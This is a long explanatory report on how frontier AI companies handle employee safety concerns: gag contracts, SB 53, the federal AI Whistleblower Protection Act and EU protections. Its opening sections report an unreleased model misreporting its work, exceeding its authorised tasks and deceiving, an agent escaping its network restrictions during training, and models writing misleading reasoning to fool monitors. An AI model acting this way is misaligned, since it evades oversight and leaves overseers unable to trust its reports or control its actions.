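In late September 2026, OpenAI shelved the release of its model GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned for October. In internal tests, Astra sometimes failed to report accurately what it had done, and it went beyond its authorised tasks without checking back. It also behaved more deceptively than its predecessor, according to Rai (2026), in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*. Saachi Jain, the head of safety systems, said that Astra "didn't quite meet the bar" for staying within its authority and telling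 users about its work.

This decision was a sacrifice for OpenAI. It had intended to put Astra, a more persistent model, into ChatGPT and its programming tool, Codex, and it cancelled the release just before its annual developer conference. Executives could have used the test results to justify going ahead, since Astra had improved in some other respects. Jain described a trade-off between safety and other goals, and Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* explains that a model trained to be more persistent with hard tasks may also be more willing to overstep its limits.

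In a separate incident on 20 September, an agent in training got around the restrictions on its internet access and reached a public chatbot. OpenAI's monitoring system raised an alert after 15 minutes, and the company stopped the run about two and a half hours later. It then stopped training, testing and tool use for its most powerful models until it had added more precautions. Anthropic says it has also delayed part of a recent model's training to improve security.

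These decisions show that safety staff can change what a company does when they have test results and a recognised role in the launch decision. They are weaker evidence of what an employee who objects alone can achieve. OpenAI has not described anyone arguing for the release, so perhaps nobody had to be overruled. The company was also under unusual scrutiny, two months after the Hugging Face hack and days after it disclosed the September incident. And an agent that exceeds its instructions and misreports its work is a bad product as well as a dangerous one. It will be harder for staff to stop the release of a model that does exactly what paying customers want but that they consider too risky to sell.

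### Did anyone warn OpenAI before the Hugging Face hack?

A documented warning about the July test would be strong evidence that internal escalation had failed, because the harm happened. None has come to light in the public statements of the researchers who worked on the investigation, although they had the knowledge and a motive to mention one. Sayidali and colleagues discuss a hypothetical employee who foresees the escape and tells the government, to show that the law might not protect that person.

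Korbak's warnings about monitoring come closest. He did not say in his post when he began making them, or that they concerned this test, so it is unclear whether managers ignored a warning or nobody foresaw the problem. If managers ignored a warning, OpenAI would need a better way of handling concerns. If nobody foresaw the problem, even a perfect reporting channel would not have helped, and the company would have needed better containment and testing.

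After the hack, employees at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind gathered to discuss whether they could control what they were building, according to The Irish Times' *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026). In September, Altman told an employee meeting that OpenAI was willing to slow down alongside rival laboratories. This response to the staff's concern depends on what competitors do.

### The Axios report of November 2026

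On 24 November Axios published the broadest account so far of disagreement inside Anthropic and OpenAI. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) draws on accounts from more than two dozen people familiar with the internal debates. They said both companies have unreleased models far more powerful than their public ones, and many employees no longer believe these can be released safely. Some think the problem can be solved, while others want the companies to stop training new models entirely. Several employees said executives had become out of touch with how severe the risks were, and some feared executives would put profits first.

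OpenAI replied that it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. An Anthropic spokesperson said that a model can be unsafe even if it never leaves the company, and that Anthropic might delay its work despite the expense. IBTimes UK's *AI Staffers at Anthropic and OpenAI Reportedly Warn* points out that neither reply addresses the charge that executives would choose profit.

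The sources also said that the most advanced models sometimes hide their reasoning or write a misleading version of it to satisfy monitors. This matches Korbak's warning and makes his concern more credible. But the sources are anonymous, so they may include the dismissed researchers or people who heard about the problem from them. The two dozen sources are also a tiny share of the two companies' thousands of staff, and people who worry more are more likely to talk to a reporter. The account is good evidence of a serious internal argument, but we can infer little from it about how many employees are on each side.

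The meaning of "out of touch" is also unclear. The leaders of both companies have publicly described the danger in much the same terms as their staff. Employees may think that executives do not understand the test results, or that they understand the results and continue anyway. More briefings would help only with the first problem.

The report reached members of Congress. Representative Greg Casar of Texas said Americans deserved to hear directly from the employees, and Senator Brian Schatz of Hawaii called it "absolutely indefensible" to wait until the next year to act.

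### Why successful escalations stay out of sight

The public record overrepresents cases in which raising a concern failed. An employee whose concern leads to another week of testing has no reason to tell a journalist, and usually has a contract that forbids it. The company rarely announces the change either, since it would have to admit that something had nearly gone wrong. Employees whose concerns change nothing are more likely to resign, and those who have resigned are more likely to talk.

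Suppose staff at a hypothetical company raise 100 safety concerns in a year and managers handle 90 of them well. One of those 90 cases becomes public, and so do four of the ten handled badly. Outsiders see five cases, four of them failures, although managers handled 90% of the concerns well. They would see the same five cases if managers had handled 60 concerns badly and 56 of the employees who raised them had been too afraid to go public. Outsiders therefore cannot tell from the public cases whether the company handles most concerns well.

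They also omit concerns that nobody raised. If the October dismissals frightened OpenAI's staff, the company may now receive fewer reports, and its managers could wrongly conclude that things have improved.

The cases can show how escalation fails. Aschenbrenner's and Turner's cases are useful for this even if they are unusual, because each includes details of who received the concern and what happened next. To learn how often escalation works, outsiders would need the companies' own records or a survey of randomly chosen staff, including people who never complained.

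### What wider data exist

Existing comparisons of AI companies, including AIWI's, mostly judge their written rules. A policy does little for employees who have never heard of it or don't trust it, and neither problem can be found by comparing documents. AIWI also campaigns for companies to publish data on how their reporting channels perform.

The Future of Life Institute's AI Safety Index grades companies from A to F. Its assessors have considered whether a company publishes its whistleblowing policy, how good the policy is, and how the company has treated people who spoke up. But they combine these with other factors, such as legal structure, into a single grade for governance and accountability. A company can therefore get a decent grade because of its structure even if its staff are afraid to report anything. The assessment of past treatment also relies on public cases, so it misses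 cases that never became public.

Better data exist for ordinary companies. In *Evidence on the Use and Efficacy of Internal Whistleblowing Systems* (2020), the accounting researchers Stephen Stubben and Kyle Welch studied more than a million internal reports by employees of American public companies. The reports came from NAVEX Global, which runs hotlines and similar systems for other firms. Stubben and Welch compared how heavily each company's staff used its system with the lawsuits and fines the company later faced.

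Companies with more internal reports had less legal trouble. In a 2018 summary for Harvard Business Review, the two researchers wrote that a one-standard-deviation increase in internal reporting was associated with 6.9% fewer pending lawsuits and 20.4% lower total settlements over three years. That increase is roughly the difference between an average company and one with more internal reporting than five in six others.

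The study does not prove that reporting prevented lawsuits. Well-run companies may encourage complaints and also break fewer laws, and the researchers could not assign hotlines to companies at random. Hotline reports also mostly concern matters such as harassment, discrimination and theft, where an investigator can establish what happened and a victim can sue. A dispute over whether a model is too dangerous to release may involve no broken rule and produce no lawsuit, so the percentages should not be applied to AI companies.

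If an AI company ever publishes the number of safety reports its staff make, a high number could mean that they trust the channel, and a low number could mean that they are afraid of it. The number of reports that changed a decision, and the time each took compared with the launch date, would be much more informative.

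## What do employment contracts stop employees from saying?

Most people who know how a frontier AI company handled a safety concern have signed a contract that limits what they can say about it. The strictest publicly known terms, at OpenAI and Google DeepMind, banned criticism for life. Both companies made concessions after the terms became public, but neither removed them for everyone.

### How the terms work together

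New staff usually sign a confidentiality agreement, which forbids them to share the company's non-public information and normally binds them after they leave. It doesn't stop them from discussing what the company has published. A non-disparagement clause forbids them to criticise the company, even using only public information. A true statement generally isn't defamation, but it can still breach a non-disparagement clause.

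The table shows how typical versions of both terms would apply to invented statements by a former employee. The exact wording of a contract could change the answers.

| Invented statement | Confidentiality agreement | Non-disparagement clause |
|---|---|---|
| "The next model comes out in March" (not public) | Forbids | Allows |
| "The next model failed a weapons test" (not public) | Forbids | Forbids |
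| "The safety report they published last week is careless" | Allows | Forbids |
| "The safety report they published last week is excellent" | Allows | Allows |
| "No company should build this technology" | Allows | Depends on the wording |

Former employees bound by both confidentiality and non-disparagement terms can praise their company's published safety reports but not criticise them, so the public hears only their favourable opinions. People can allow for this if they know about the non-disparagement clause, but some agreements also forbid employees to reveal that they signed. The public may then mistake their silence for approval.

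Equity can make these terms much easier to enforce. A company normally has to sue a former employee who breaks a contract, which is slow and draws attention to the criticism. If the contract lets the company cancel the former employee's shares, that person has to sue to get them back. A private company can also exclude critics from the share sales it organises.

### OpenAI's exit papers

When Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI in 2024, he refused to sign a lifelong non-disparagement agreement. This put nearly $2 million in vested equity at risk, according to Sayidali and colleagues. Kokotajlo later wrote that the equity was probably at least 85% of his family's net worth. Refusing kept him free to criticise OpenAI, but he still couldn't reveal its secrets because of the confidentiality agreement he had signed on joining.

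The journalist Kelsey Piper published the terms of OpenAI's exit agreement in Vox on 17 May 2024, days after Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike resigned. In a passage quoted by Willison (2024), she wrote that the agreement banned former employees from criticising OpenAI for the rest of their lives, and that even acknowledging its existence was a violation. People who refused to sign, or who signed and then broke the agreement, could lose all their vested equity, so OpenAI was threatening to take back past pay rather than offering extra money for silence.

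Sam Altman replied that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested equity and would not do so if people refused to sign. He admitted that the exit papers had contained a provision about cancelling equity. Pixel Envy's *OpenAI Documents Reveal Punitive Tactics Toward Former Employees* quotes him as saying he had not known about it and was "genuinely embarrassed".

Vox then obtained documents that cast doubt on Altman's account. According to Gizmodo, Altman, chief strategy officer Jason Kwon and former head of personnel Diane Yoon had reportedly signed some of the papers with the equity provisions. Chief operating officer Brad Lightcap had reportedly signed the non-disclosure agreement. Altman may have been telling the truth, since executives sign many documents without reading every clause, but he had still approved the terms. Some departing employees had a week to choose between signing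 and risking their equity, which is little time to find a lawyer and understand the papers.

On 23 May OpenAI told former staff that it had not cancelled any vested equity and would not do so, whether or not they had signed. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Releases Former Staffers From Non-Disparagement Clauses* (2024) reports that the company also released most of them from the ban on criticism. The release did not cover mutual agreements, in which OpenAI had also promised not to criticise the former employee. OpenAI said it would remove non-disparagement clauses from its standard exit papers. Kokotajlo could therefore keep his equity and still speak, and in June he helped publish the open letter on a right to warn.

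OpenAI's threat to take people's equity could have kept them quiet even if, as Altman claims, the company never took any. If everyone signs and stays quiet because of a threat, the company never has to carry it out. To measure the effect, outsiders would need to know how many people signed and what they would otherwise have said.

### The complaint to the Securities and Exchange Commission

In July 2024 the Washington Post reported that whistleblowers had complained about OpenAI to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which enforces American investment law. They alleged that OpenAI's agreements

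- required employees to get the company's consent before giving information to federal authorities,
- made them give up the rewards that the government pays to some whistleblowers, and
- did not exempt reports to the SEC from the ban on criticism.

OpenAI replied that its whistleblowing policy protected employees' right to make protected disclosures, and that it had already removed non-disparagement terms from its exit process.

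The complaint relied on an SEC rule against impeding people from reporting possible securities law violations to the agency. The rule covers much less than Kokotajlo wanted. A warning that a lawful model is too dangerous may involve no securities violation, and the rule does not protect a newspaper interview.

The SEC generally keeps such complaints confidential, and by mid-2025 it had announced no penalty against OpenAI over this one. But it had fined other companies for similar terms. In 2015 it fined the engineering company KBR $130,000 for making witnesses in internal investigations promise not to discuss them without the legal department's permission, even though it found no case in which KBR had stopped anyone from reporting. In 2023 it fined Monolith Resources, a privately held energy company, $225,000 over exit agreements in which staff gave up whistleblower rewards. These cases suggest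 that being privately held, or never having enforced the terms, would not be enough of a defense for OpenAI. However, fines of this size would not deter a company worth tens of billions of dollars.

### Anthropic's agreements

In mid-2024 a LessWrong user claimed that Anthropic had also used secret non-disparagement agreements. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, replied there in July, acknowledging that the company had included non-disparagement terms by default in severance agreements and in some employment contracts outside the United States. He said Anthropic had never tied the terms to vested equity and had been removing them since 1 June, nine days after OpenAI's reversal. The timing suggests the scandal at OpenAI prompted Anthropic to check its own contracts.

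McCandlish said that anyone who had signed such an agreement was free to say so, and regretted that some agreements had been unclear about this. He also promised not to enforce the old terms against people who raised safety concerns. The promise did not cover criticism of Anthropic on other subjects, such as its treatment of staff. Neel Nanda, a former employee, asked about this and later reported that the company had released him from his agreement entirely.

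In October 2024 Anthropic added a version of this promise to its Responsible Scaling Policy. Any non-disparagement clause it offered would not prevent people from raising safety concerns or revealing that the clause existed. Former employees can rely on a written policy more easily than on a comment on a discussion site, though the company can revise the policy.

### Google DeepMind's lifelong clause

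In October 2026, Andreas Kirsch published a term from a confidentiality agreement he had signed in 2024, when OpenAI and Anthropic were dropping similar terms. He wrote that it "forbids any criticism forever" and that it made no exception for protected disclosures, IBTimes UK reports. The Washington Post reviewed a British employee's contract in which the ban also continued after employment and had no end date, according to Spider's Web's *Google rozwija potężną AI. Pracownicy żądają prawa do ostrzegania*. *Google Staffers Say They're Being Silenced From Telling the Public the Truth* (Wilkins, 2026) reports that many staff had to sign the clause to get the job.

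After resigning over Google's military work, Sofia Liguori openly broke her non-disparagement clause. *Google DeepMind Engineer Resigns in Protest of Pentagon Contract* (Biddle, 2026) reports that her job had been to help route power through electrical grids. She told the BBC that, in principle, she could not criticise Google for the rest of her life. Much of her criticism concerned military contracts that the press had already reported. A confidentiality agreement would do little to stop such criticism, but a non-disparagement clause covers it.

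Her interview led other British employees to check their own contracts, and some found the same clause, which they may have missed or forgotten. The Google executive's promise not to enforce the clause covers only people who leave, so current employees are still bound by it. New hires are also bound, because Google removed only the "post-termination aspect" of the clause from their contracts.

Current staff want Google to delete the clause from existing contracts too, according to NDTV's *Google AI Staff Want Freedom To Warn Public About Risks*. Clubic explains that this would give them a clear legal guarantee. An executive's promise is weaker because a later executive could withdraw it. An English court might stop Google from suing someone who had relied on the promise, but that person would have to argue this in court. Google could remove the uncertainty by writing to everyone who signed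 the clause and permanently giving it up. No such amendment had become public by early December 2026.

From January 2027, British law will void contract terms, including non-disparagement clauses, that stop workers from speaking about harassment or discrimination. VWV's *NDA Restrictions In Harassment And Discrimination Cases Will Now Take Effect* (2026) explains that the change applies only to new agreements. It also does not cover criticism of a company's AI models or military contracts.

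Google has less financial power over former staff than OpenAI had in 2024. Its parent company's shares trade publicly, so people who have received their shares can sell them without Google's help. Google would probably have to sue a former employee to enforce the clause, though it could discipline or dismiss a current one.

### Why an unenforceable clause can still silence people

One DeepMind employee doubted that Google could enforce the clause, and concluded that its purpose was to "basically intimidate people". British law voids contract terms to the extent that they stop a protected disclosure. But employees have to decide whether to speak before a court rules on their case, and if the contract lists no exceptions, they can't tell from it that the law might protect them.

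Suppose a former employee has $2 million in equity that the company can try to cancel. All the numbers here are invented. The employee thinks there is a 10% chance that the company will try to cancel the equity if they criticise it. Fighting the case would cost $300,000 in legal fees, with a 5% chance of losing the equity as well. The expected cost of speaking is 0.1 × ($300,000 + 0.05 × $2,000,000) = $40,000. Even if the employee were certain to win in court, it would be $30,000, because most of the cost is legal fees.

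That is a modest sum for someone with $2 million, but the employee bears it alone, while the public gets most of the benefit. A risk-averse employee may also care more about the worst outcome than the average one. In Britain the loser usually pays much of the winner's legal costs, which makes speaking cheaper for someone with a strong case and more expensive for someone with a weak one.

Research on non-compete clauses, which bar people from taking jobs with competitors, suggests that contract terms can deter people even when courts won't enforce them. For *The Behavioral Effects of (Unenforceable) Contracts* (2020), Evan Starr, J.J. Prescott and Norman Bishara surveyed about 11,500 American workers. Even in states where courts do not enforce these clauses, workers often gave them as an important reason for turning down a competitor's offer. Workers who thought a lawsuit was likely were more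 likely to do so. People may weigh a job offer differently from a public warning, but in both cases they have to guess what their employer would do.

Employees may also fear consequences unrelated to their contracts, and deleting a contract clause would not remove that fear. Google forbids retaliation, but Hindustan Times' *Google DeepMind employees resign over Pentagon AI deals, citing ethical concerns* reports that staff feared that speaking publicly about Google's military work could damage their careers.

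Liguori said in Ette Media's *Public still unaware of Google’s complicity* (2026) that people's "perception of the boundaries" differs from "the real boundaries". Google's promise showed she was right that staff could test them, but she could not have known this in advance, and another company might have sued. The publicity probably protected her too, because suing her would have drawn more attention to the clause and her criticism.

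### What companies have good reason to protect

Companies have a strong case for confidentiality agreements. A training method that cost hundreds of millions of dollars to develop may lose its legal protection as a trade secret once it becomes public. Details of how a company guards its model weights could help someone steal them. Staff also need to be able to argue frankly about whether a model is safe. If they expect their words to reach the press, they may avoid putting doubts in writing, and managers may invite fewer people to the discussion.

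A non-disparagement clause adds little protection for non-public information, such as trade secrets, security details and the contents of private meetings, because an ordinary confidentiality agreement already covers it. The clause makes a difference mainly when someone criticises the company using public information or gives an opinion. It therefore mostly protects the company's reputation, which matters for sales, recruitment and its share price.

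A company can have honest reasons for wanting protection from its employees' criticism. As Spider's Web points out, employees who criticise their employer may misjudge a risk, lack the business context, or disagree with a lawful decision. Their criticism can also be hard to answer. If a former safety researcher calls a company reckless, listeners may assume the researcher has seen something alarming, and the company may be unable to correct them without revealing confidential test results.

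This is a real problem, but a lifelong ban on criticism is a poor answer. A frontier AI company can reply publicly, and it can show confidential results to an outside evaluator who then reports a conclusion. Defamation law already deals with seriously damaging falsehoods, but the ban also covers well-founded criticism.

Non-disparagement terms are easier to defend when they settle a personal dispute, such as a claim of unfair dismissal. Both sides may want to stop attacking each other, and the employee can have a lawyer and receive money for agreeing. An exception for safety concerns would still make sense, because paying one employee does not compensate the people a dangerous model might harm.

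Companies also have a better case for restricting current employees than former ones. Customers and colleagues would find it hard to work with someone who publicly attacks the company every week, and an employee who wants to do that can leave. But current employees have the most recent knowledge, and a ban on all criticism would stop a researcher from saying that a published safety report is misleading. A narrower clause could forbid personal abuse and speaking for the company without permission, but let staff criticise published safety claims.

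## When does the law protect an employee who reports a danger?

Some laws override the contracts that keep employees quiet, but only for protected disclosures, and the conditions for protection vary by jurisdiction. The condition that causes AI employees the most trouble is what the report must be about, because American whistleblower law mostly covers reports of lawbreaking, and many of the dangers these employees fear involve no lawbreaking.

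American employers can usually dismiss people for any reason that no statute forbids. Congress has passed whistleblower laws on particular subjects, such as investor fraud, aviation and nuclear safety, but no general one for employees of private companies. Government employees have broader protection and, as Sayidali and colleagues explain, may report a "substantial and specific" danger to public health or safety even if nobody has broken a law. An engineer at OpenAI who thinks that a lawful release has a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing a pandemic has no such right under federal law.

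One argument for protecting only employees who report lawbreaking is that a judge can compare a company's conduct with a statute, but has no similar standard for deciding whether a model is too dangerous to release. Employers may also worry that anyone who expects to be dismissed will claim to have warned of a danger. But legislators often forbid a danger only after someone has told them about it, so this rule can leave early warnings unprotected. Legislators can narrow this gap by protecting reports of danger directly, or by giving companies new safety duties, which makes more of what employees fear illegal. California has done some of both.

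### California's SB 53

California's *Senate Bill No. 53* (SB 53, 2025) took effect in January 2026. It applies to companies that have trained, or started to train, a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Those with annual revenue above $500 million count as "large" developers and have extra duties.

SB 53 gives special protection only to employees "responsible for assessing, managing, or addressing risk of critical safety incidents". These incidents include deaths caused by a model that was stolen or that its developer can no longer control. Someone who tests models for dangerous abilities qualifies, and a security engineer who guards model weights probably does. A researcher who makes models more capable may not, even if they notice a danger first. The protection does not cover independent contractors. *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell,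 2025) reports that late amendments narrowed eligibility and weakened safeguards that critics had wanted.

A covered employee must have reasonable cause to believe that the information shows either that

- the company's activities pose a specific and substantial danger to public health or safety because of a catastrophic risk, or
- the company has broken SB 53's rules on safety and transparency.

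A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, escaping the control of its developer or user, or carrying out a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human supervision.

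This definition excludes a danger that might kill 40 people and a slow harm spread over thousands of separate incidents. It also excludes lawful activity of the federal government, so this ground does not protect an employee who fears what the Pentagon will lawfully do with a model. SB 53 sets no minimum probability, so the engineer who fears a pandemic could argue that a 1 in 1,000 chance of a million deaths is material, and the company could argue that it is speculation.

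The protection for reporting broken rules may prove more useful, because the employee does not have to prove that the model is dangerous. Large developers must publish a safety framework and comply with it, so a company that skips a test promised in its framework has broken the law. They also may not make misleading statements about catastrophic risk or their compliance, unless the statements were reasonable and made in good faith. The state's attorney general can seek a penalty of up to $1 million per violation.

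But a company can narrow this ground for protection by promising less, as Anthropic did when it turned many of its safety commitments into public goals in February 2026.

Employees outside the covered group can still use section 1102.5 of California's Labor Code, a general law that protects people who report lawbreaking. SB 53 leaves it in place. A researcher who works on training methods is therefore protected when reporting a skipped test that the framework required, but has no clear protection for reporting a danger that breaks no rule.

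Covered employees may report to the attorney general, to a federal authority, to someone with authority over them, or to another covered employee who can investigate or correct the problem. The list does not include journalists or outside evaluators such as METR, even when talking to evaluators is part of the employee's job.

Large developers must also run an internal process for anonymous reports. The California Legislature set a lower standard for these reports, requiring only a good-faith belief that there is a danger or a violation. The company must update the employee every month on its investigation and any action it has taken. At least once a quarter, it must share the reports and its responses with its officers and directors, except those accused in a report. OpenAI's published policy sets no deadlines for AI safety concerns, so the law entitles its Californian testers to monthly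 updates that the policy doesn't guarantee. The update requirement doesn't oblige the company to finish investigating before a launch.

An employee who suffers retaliation can sue and recover legal fees. The court can also order the company to stop the retaliation while the case continues, and must consider whether the company's conduct would frighten colleagues out of reporting. An appeal does not suspend this order. SB 53 prohibits developers from entering into contracts that prevent these disclosures, which goes further than cancelling gag clauses.

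Developers must also tell covered staff about their rights, by posting notices at work or writing to them each year. In *California's New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections*, Luskin (2025) criticises the law but credits it with recognising that employees need such reminders. From 2027 the attorney general will publish an annual report with anonymised information about the employee reports the office has reviewed. If it includes the number of reports, outsiders will have their first official count of how often staff use this route.

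### New York and Illinois

New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, requires frontier developers to publish safety plans and report incidents, but contains no whistleblower protections. Employees in New York can instead rely on section 740 of the state's Labor Law. It protects current and former employees, and many independent contractors, who reasonably believe that their employer's conduct breaks a law or poses a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety. They don't need to work in safety, and the danger doesn't need to involve 50 deaths. Before going to a public body, they normally have to make a good-faith effort to tell the employer, with some exceptions, such as when they reasonably fear that a supervisor would destroy evidence.

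Sayidali and colleagues treat New York as the exception among the states. Illinois should count as another, because its general Whistleblower Act has covered good-faith reports of substantial and specific dangers since January 2025. Employees in Illinois can use that act regardless of what protections SB 315, the state's frontier AI law, adds.

A junior programmer in New York who reports a danger that breaks no law may have better protection than a colleague in San Francisco with the same evidence. California's weaker protection matters more because so many frontier AI employees work there.

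### The federal AI Whistleblower Protection Act

Senator Chuck Grassley, an Iowa Republican, introduced a bill in May 2025 that would bring the danger standard to the whole American AI industry. Under the U.S. Congress' *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (2025), employers could not punish people for reporting an "AI security vulnerability" or an "AI violation". A vulnerability is a security lapse that could let someone steal or otherwise acquire state-of-the-art AI. A violation is either

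- a breach of federal law connected with developing, deploying or using AI, or
- a failure to respond appropriately to a substantial and specific danger that AI may pose to public safety, public health or national security.

The bill would cover current and former employees and independent contractors, whatever their role. They would need only a reasonable belief, even if it turned out to be mistaken. They could report to a regulator, a law enforcement agency, the Attorney General, any member or committee of Congress, or someone inside the company who can act. The bill would not protect disclosures to the press.

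Someone who suffers retaliation would complain to the Department of Labor and could take the case to a federal jury if the department had not decided within 180 days. A successful claimant would get their job back, twice their lost pay with interest, and compensation that includes legal costs. No contract could waive these rights or force the employee into arbitration first.

Employees may have only 90 days to file a complaint under the proposed federal AI whistleblower bill. Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026) mentions a six-year period for bringing a claim, but that limit applies to the lawsuit, and the employee has to complain to the Department of Labor before suing. The bill borrows its procedure for that complaint from an aviation whistleblower law with a 90-day deadline. Unless Congress clarifies this, a court may decide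 that an employee who waits a year has missed the deadline.

#### The case for and against the bill

Under the proposed AI Whistleblower Protection Act, people who report a danger would not have to prove that anyone had broken a law (Luskin, *What the AI Whistleblower Protection Act Would Mean for Tech Workers*). Sayidali and colleagues add that federal law has used this danger standard for decades, and that courts have not required a catastrophe before protecting someone. Twenty-two groups wrote in support of the bill (Senate Judiciary Committee, *Support Grows for AI Whistleblower Protection Act*). Brad Carson of Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, argued that employees know at first hand about practices that may threaten the public (quoted by Senator Coons's office, 2025).

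Opponents can object that the bill covers far more than frontier AI. Its definition of AI includes any system that learns from data, except common products such as word processors, and it applies to nearly every employer. A bank that dismisses an analyst who complained about its credit software could face a federal case. A narrower bill could apply only to companies above a computing or revenue threshold, as SB 53 does, but it would not protect employees who see something dangerous at smaller firms.

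Another objection is that "appropriately" gives employers little guidance. Experts disagree about how companies should respond to many AI risks, so a jury might have to choose between them. The reasonable-belief requirement reduces this problem because the jury would not need to decide who was right about the model. But the jury would still have to decide whether an informed person could have held the employee's view, which is hard when informed people's estimates differ by a factor of a thousand.

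The bill also lets employees take sensitive material to any of the 535 members of Congress, few of whom have staff who can assess a model or store its secrets safely. It protects only "lawful" acts, so it would not cover disclosing classified information. An employee with a test record that could help someone make a pathogen needs a more suitable recipient. Congress could name one agency with secure systems and technical experts, while still letting employees tell their representatives that a problem exists.

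Sayidali and colleagues support the bill but think it leaves three gaps, which Congress could close with tools from other federal whistleblower laws. They praise the rules that followed the 2008 financial crisis for targeting the ways companies buy silence. That approach would help here, because Grassley's bill makes a waiver unenforceable but doesn't penalise a company for asking people to sign one, so an employee who reads only the contract might still keep quiet. An amendment could forbid such terms, as SB 53 does.

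The bill's financial remedies are another weak point. Twice the lost salary is little compensation for someone who loses millions of dollars in unvested shares. A court might well compensate lost equity, because the bill bans discrimination in "post-employment" conditions and allows compensatory damages, but a clause explicitly covering equity would spare employees the uncertainty.

#### Where the bill stands

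The bill went to the Senate's Health, Education, Labor and Pensions Committee on the day Grassley introduced it, and BillTrack50 still listed that referral as the bill's last action a year later. In June 2026 Grassley and Senator Chris Coons, a Delaware Democrat, proposed nearly the same text as an amendment to the annual defence bill, which Congress almost always passes.

In late September, Grassley tried to pass his bill by unanimous consent. This procedure is quick, but a single objection defeats it (KUNC, *Senate leaves a lot undone as it wraps up its work*, 2026). Republican senators blocked similar attempts on two AI safety bills that month (Lau, Frame and colleagues, *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, 2026). Legal 500 reports that Grassley's bill was still pending on 5 November, so his attempt had also failed.

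The bill will lapse unless the outgoing Congress passes it before the new one meets in January 2027. The midterm elections on 3 November gave Democrats 56 of the 100 Senate seats and at least 259 in the House (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*). The bill's most likely route to passage was the defence bill, but at the end of November lawmakers were still arguing over what to add to it. Senator John Kennedy had predicted in September that passing an AI bill would probably be impossible even between the elections and January (Everett and Gold, 2026, *Congress' AI safety window is closing*).

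The bill's prospects may improve in 2027, since four of its seven Senate sponsors were Democrats. Democrats will still need some Republican votes to reach the 60 usually required to end debate in the Senate. President Trump, who dismissed warnings about AI safety as a "hoax" in September, could also veto it.

### What federal pre-emption would do

Congress can override, or pre-empt, state laws such as SB 53. Grassley's bill would leave state protections in place, but other proposals in Congress would replace state AI laws with federal rules, and employees could lose some protection as a result.

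In June 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, published the draft Great American AI Act. It combined whistleblower protections with a three-year ban on state laws governing how companies develop models, according to Semafor's *Washington weighs new bipartisan AI proposal*. States could still regulate models after their release and pass AI-related laws of "general applicability", as FedScoop's *Bipartisan 'Great American AI Act' draft proposes new federal AI governance framework* explains. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) cites Trahan's office as saying that the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois would come under federal control.

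General whistleblower laws would probably survive this. New York's section 740 applies to restaurants as much as to AI companies, so it is hard to call it a rule about model development. SB 53's anonymous reporting process and monthly updates are at much greater risk because they apply only to frontier developers.

California's section 1102.5 would survive too but could cover fewer reports. It protects employees who report that their company has broken some other law. If Congress cancelled SB 53's duty to follow a published framework, an engineer who reported that the company had skipped a test the framework required would no longer be reporting a violation, unless a federal law imposed the same duty.

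The sponsors have since split the draft into 11 bills, and Obernolte hoped to combine them again for a vote in December. If Congress passes only some of them, it could override state safety laws without passing the whistleblower protections meant to accompany the change. Trahan's later version of the main safety bill would override only state laws that are less strict.

Anthropic's draft bill would also have overridden SB 53, according to *October 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). After criticism from AI safety advocates, the company said it would revise that part. Employees have reason to check whether any such bill preserves state whistleblower rights.

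### What changes when a company lists its shares

Anthropic's staff gained another set of protections when the company listed on the Nasdaq. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 bars listed companies from retaliating against employees who report conduct that they reasonably believe to be securities fraud, certain other frauds or a breach of the SEC's rules. Employees can report to a supervisor, a federal agency or Congress. The Act can also protect employees of a listed company's contractors.

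The board's audit committee must also set up a way for employees to report accounting and auditing concerns anonymously. A safety tester's complaint usually has nothing to do with accounting, so the committee need not handle it through that process.

Sarbanes-Oxley protects employees who report AI dangers mainly when a company misleads investors about those dangers. If Anthropic told shareholders that it completes every dangerous-capability test before a release, and managers secretly cut one short, an employee could report possible fraud. The employee would have to explain why investors would care, which is easier for a test that could delay a major product than for a minor test.

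Employees have less to report when their company discloses its risks. Anthropic warned in its prospectus that its technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", so it would be hard to claim that the company hid the general danger from investors. An employee would need to show that a specific statement was false. Google, Meta and Microsoft have been subject to these rules for years, while OpenAI had not listed its shares by early December 2026.

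### The European Union

Since August 2026, the EU's Whistleblower Directive has protected people who report breaches of the AI Act, the EU's main law on AI. The directive covers employees, contractors, job applicants and former staff. To be protected, they need reasonable grounds to believe that their information is true and concerns a breach of EU law. They can report to an authority without telling the company first.

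Like most American law, the directive protects employees on the condition that they report lawbreaking. But the AI Act makes more conduct illegal than American law does. Companies that offer the most capable general models in the EU must test them, assess and reduce "systemic" risks, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft. An employee who thinks a company has ignored a serious danger can therefore often describe this as a breach of these duties. The directive also covers conduct that technically obeys a rule but defeats its purpose.

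The European Commission's AI Office, which enforces these duties, opened an encrypted reporting tool in November 2025. People who work with a model provider can use it to report and answer follow-up questions anonymously, in any official EU language. Until August 2026 the office could promise confidentiality, but the directive did not yet protect someone just for reporting a breach of the AI Act.

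The directive also protects some disclosures to the press. Employees can go public if they have reported to an authority and nobody has taken appropriate action in time, normally within three months. They can do so immediately if they reasonably believe there is an imminent or manifest danger to the public.

Each member state applies the directive through its own law, and some go further. Ireland, for example, also protects workers who report that they reasonably believe someone's health or safety is likely to be endangered. An employee in San Francisco can send a report to the AI Office, but would struggle to get an American employer to obey European rules on dismissal.

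### Britain

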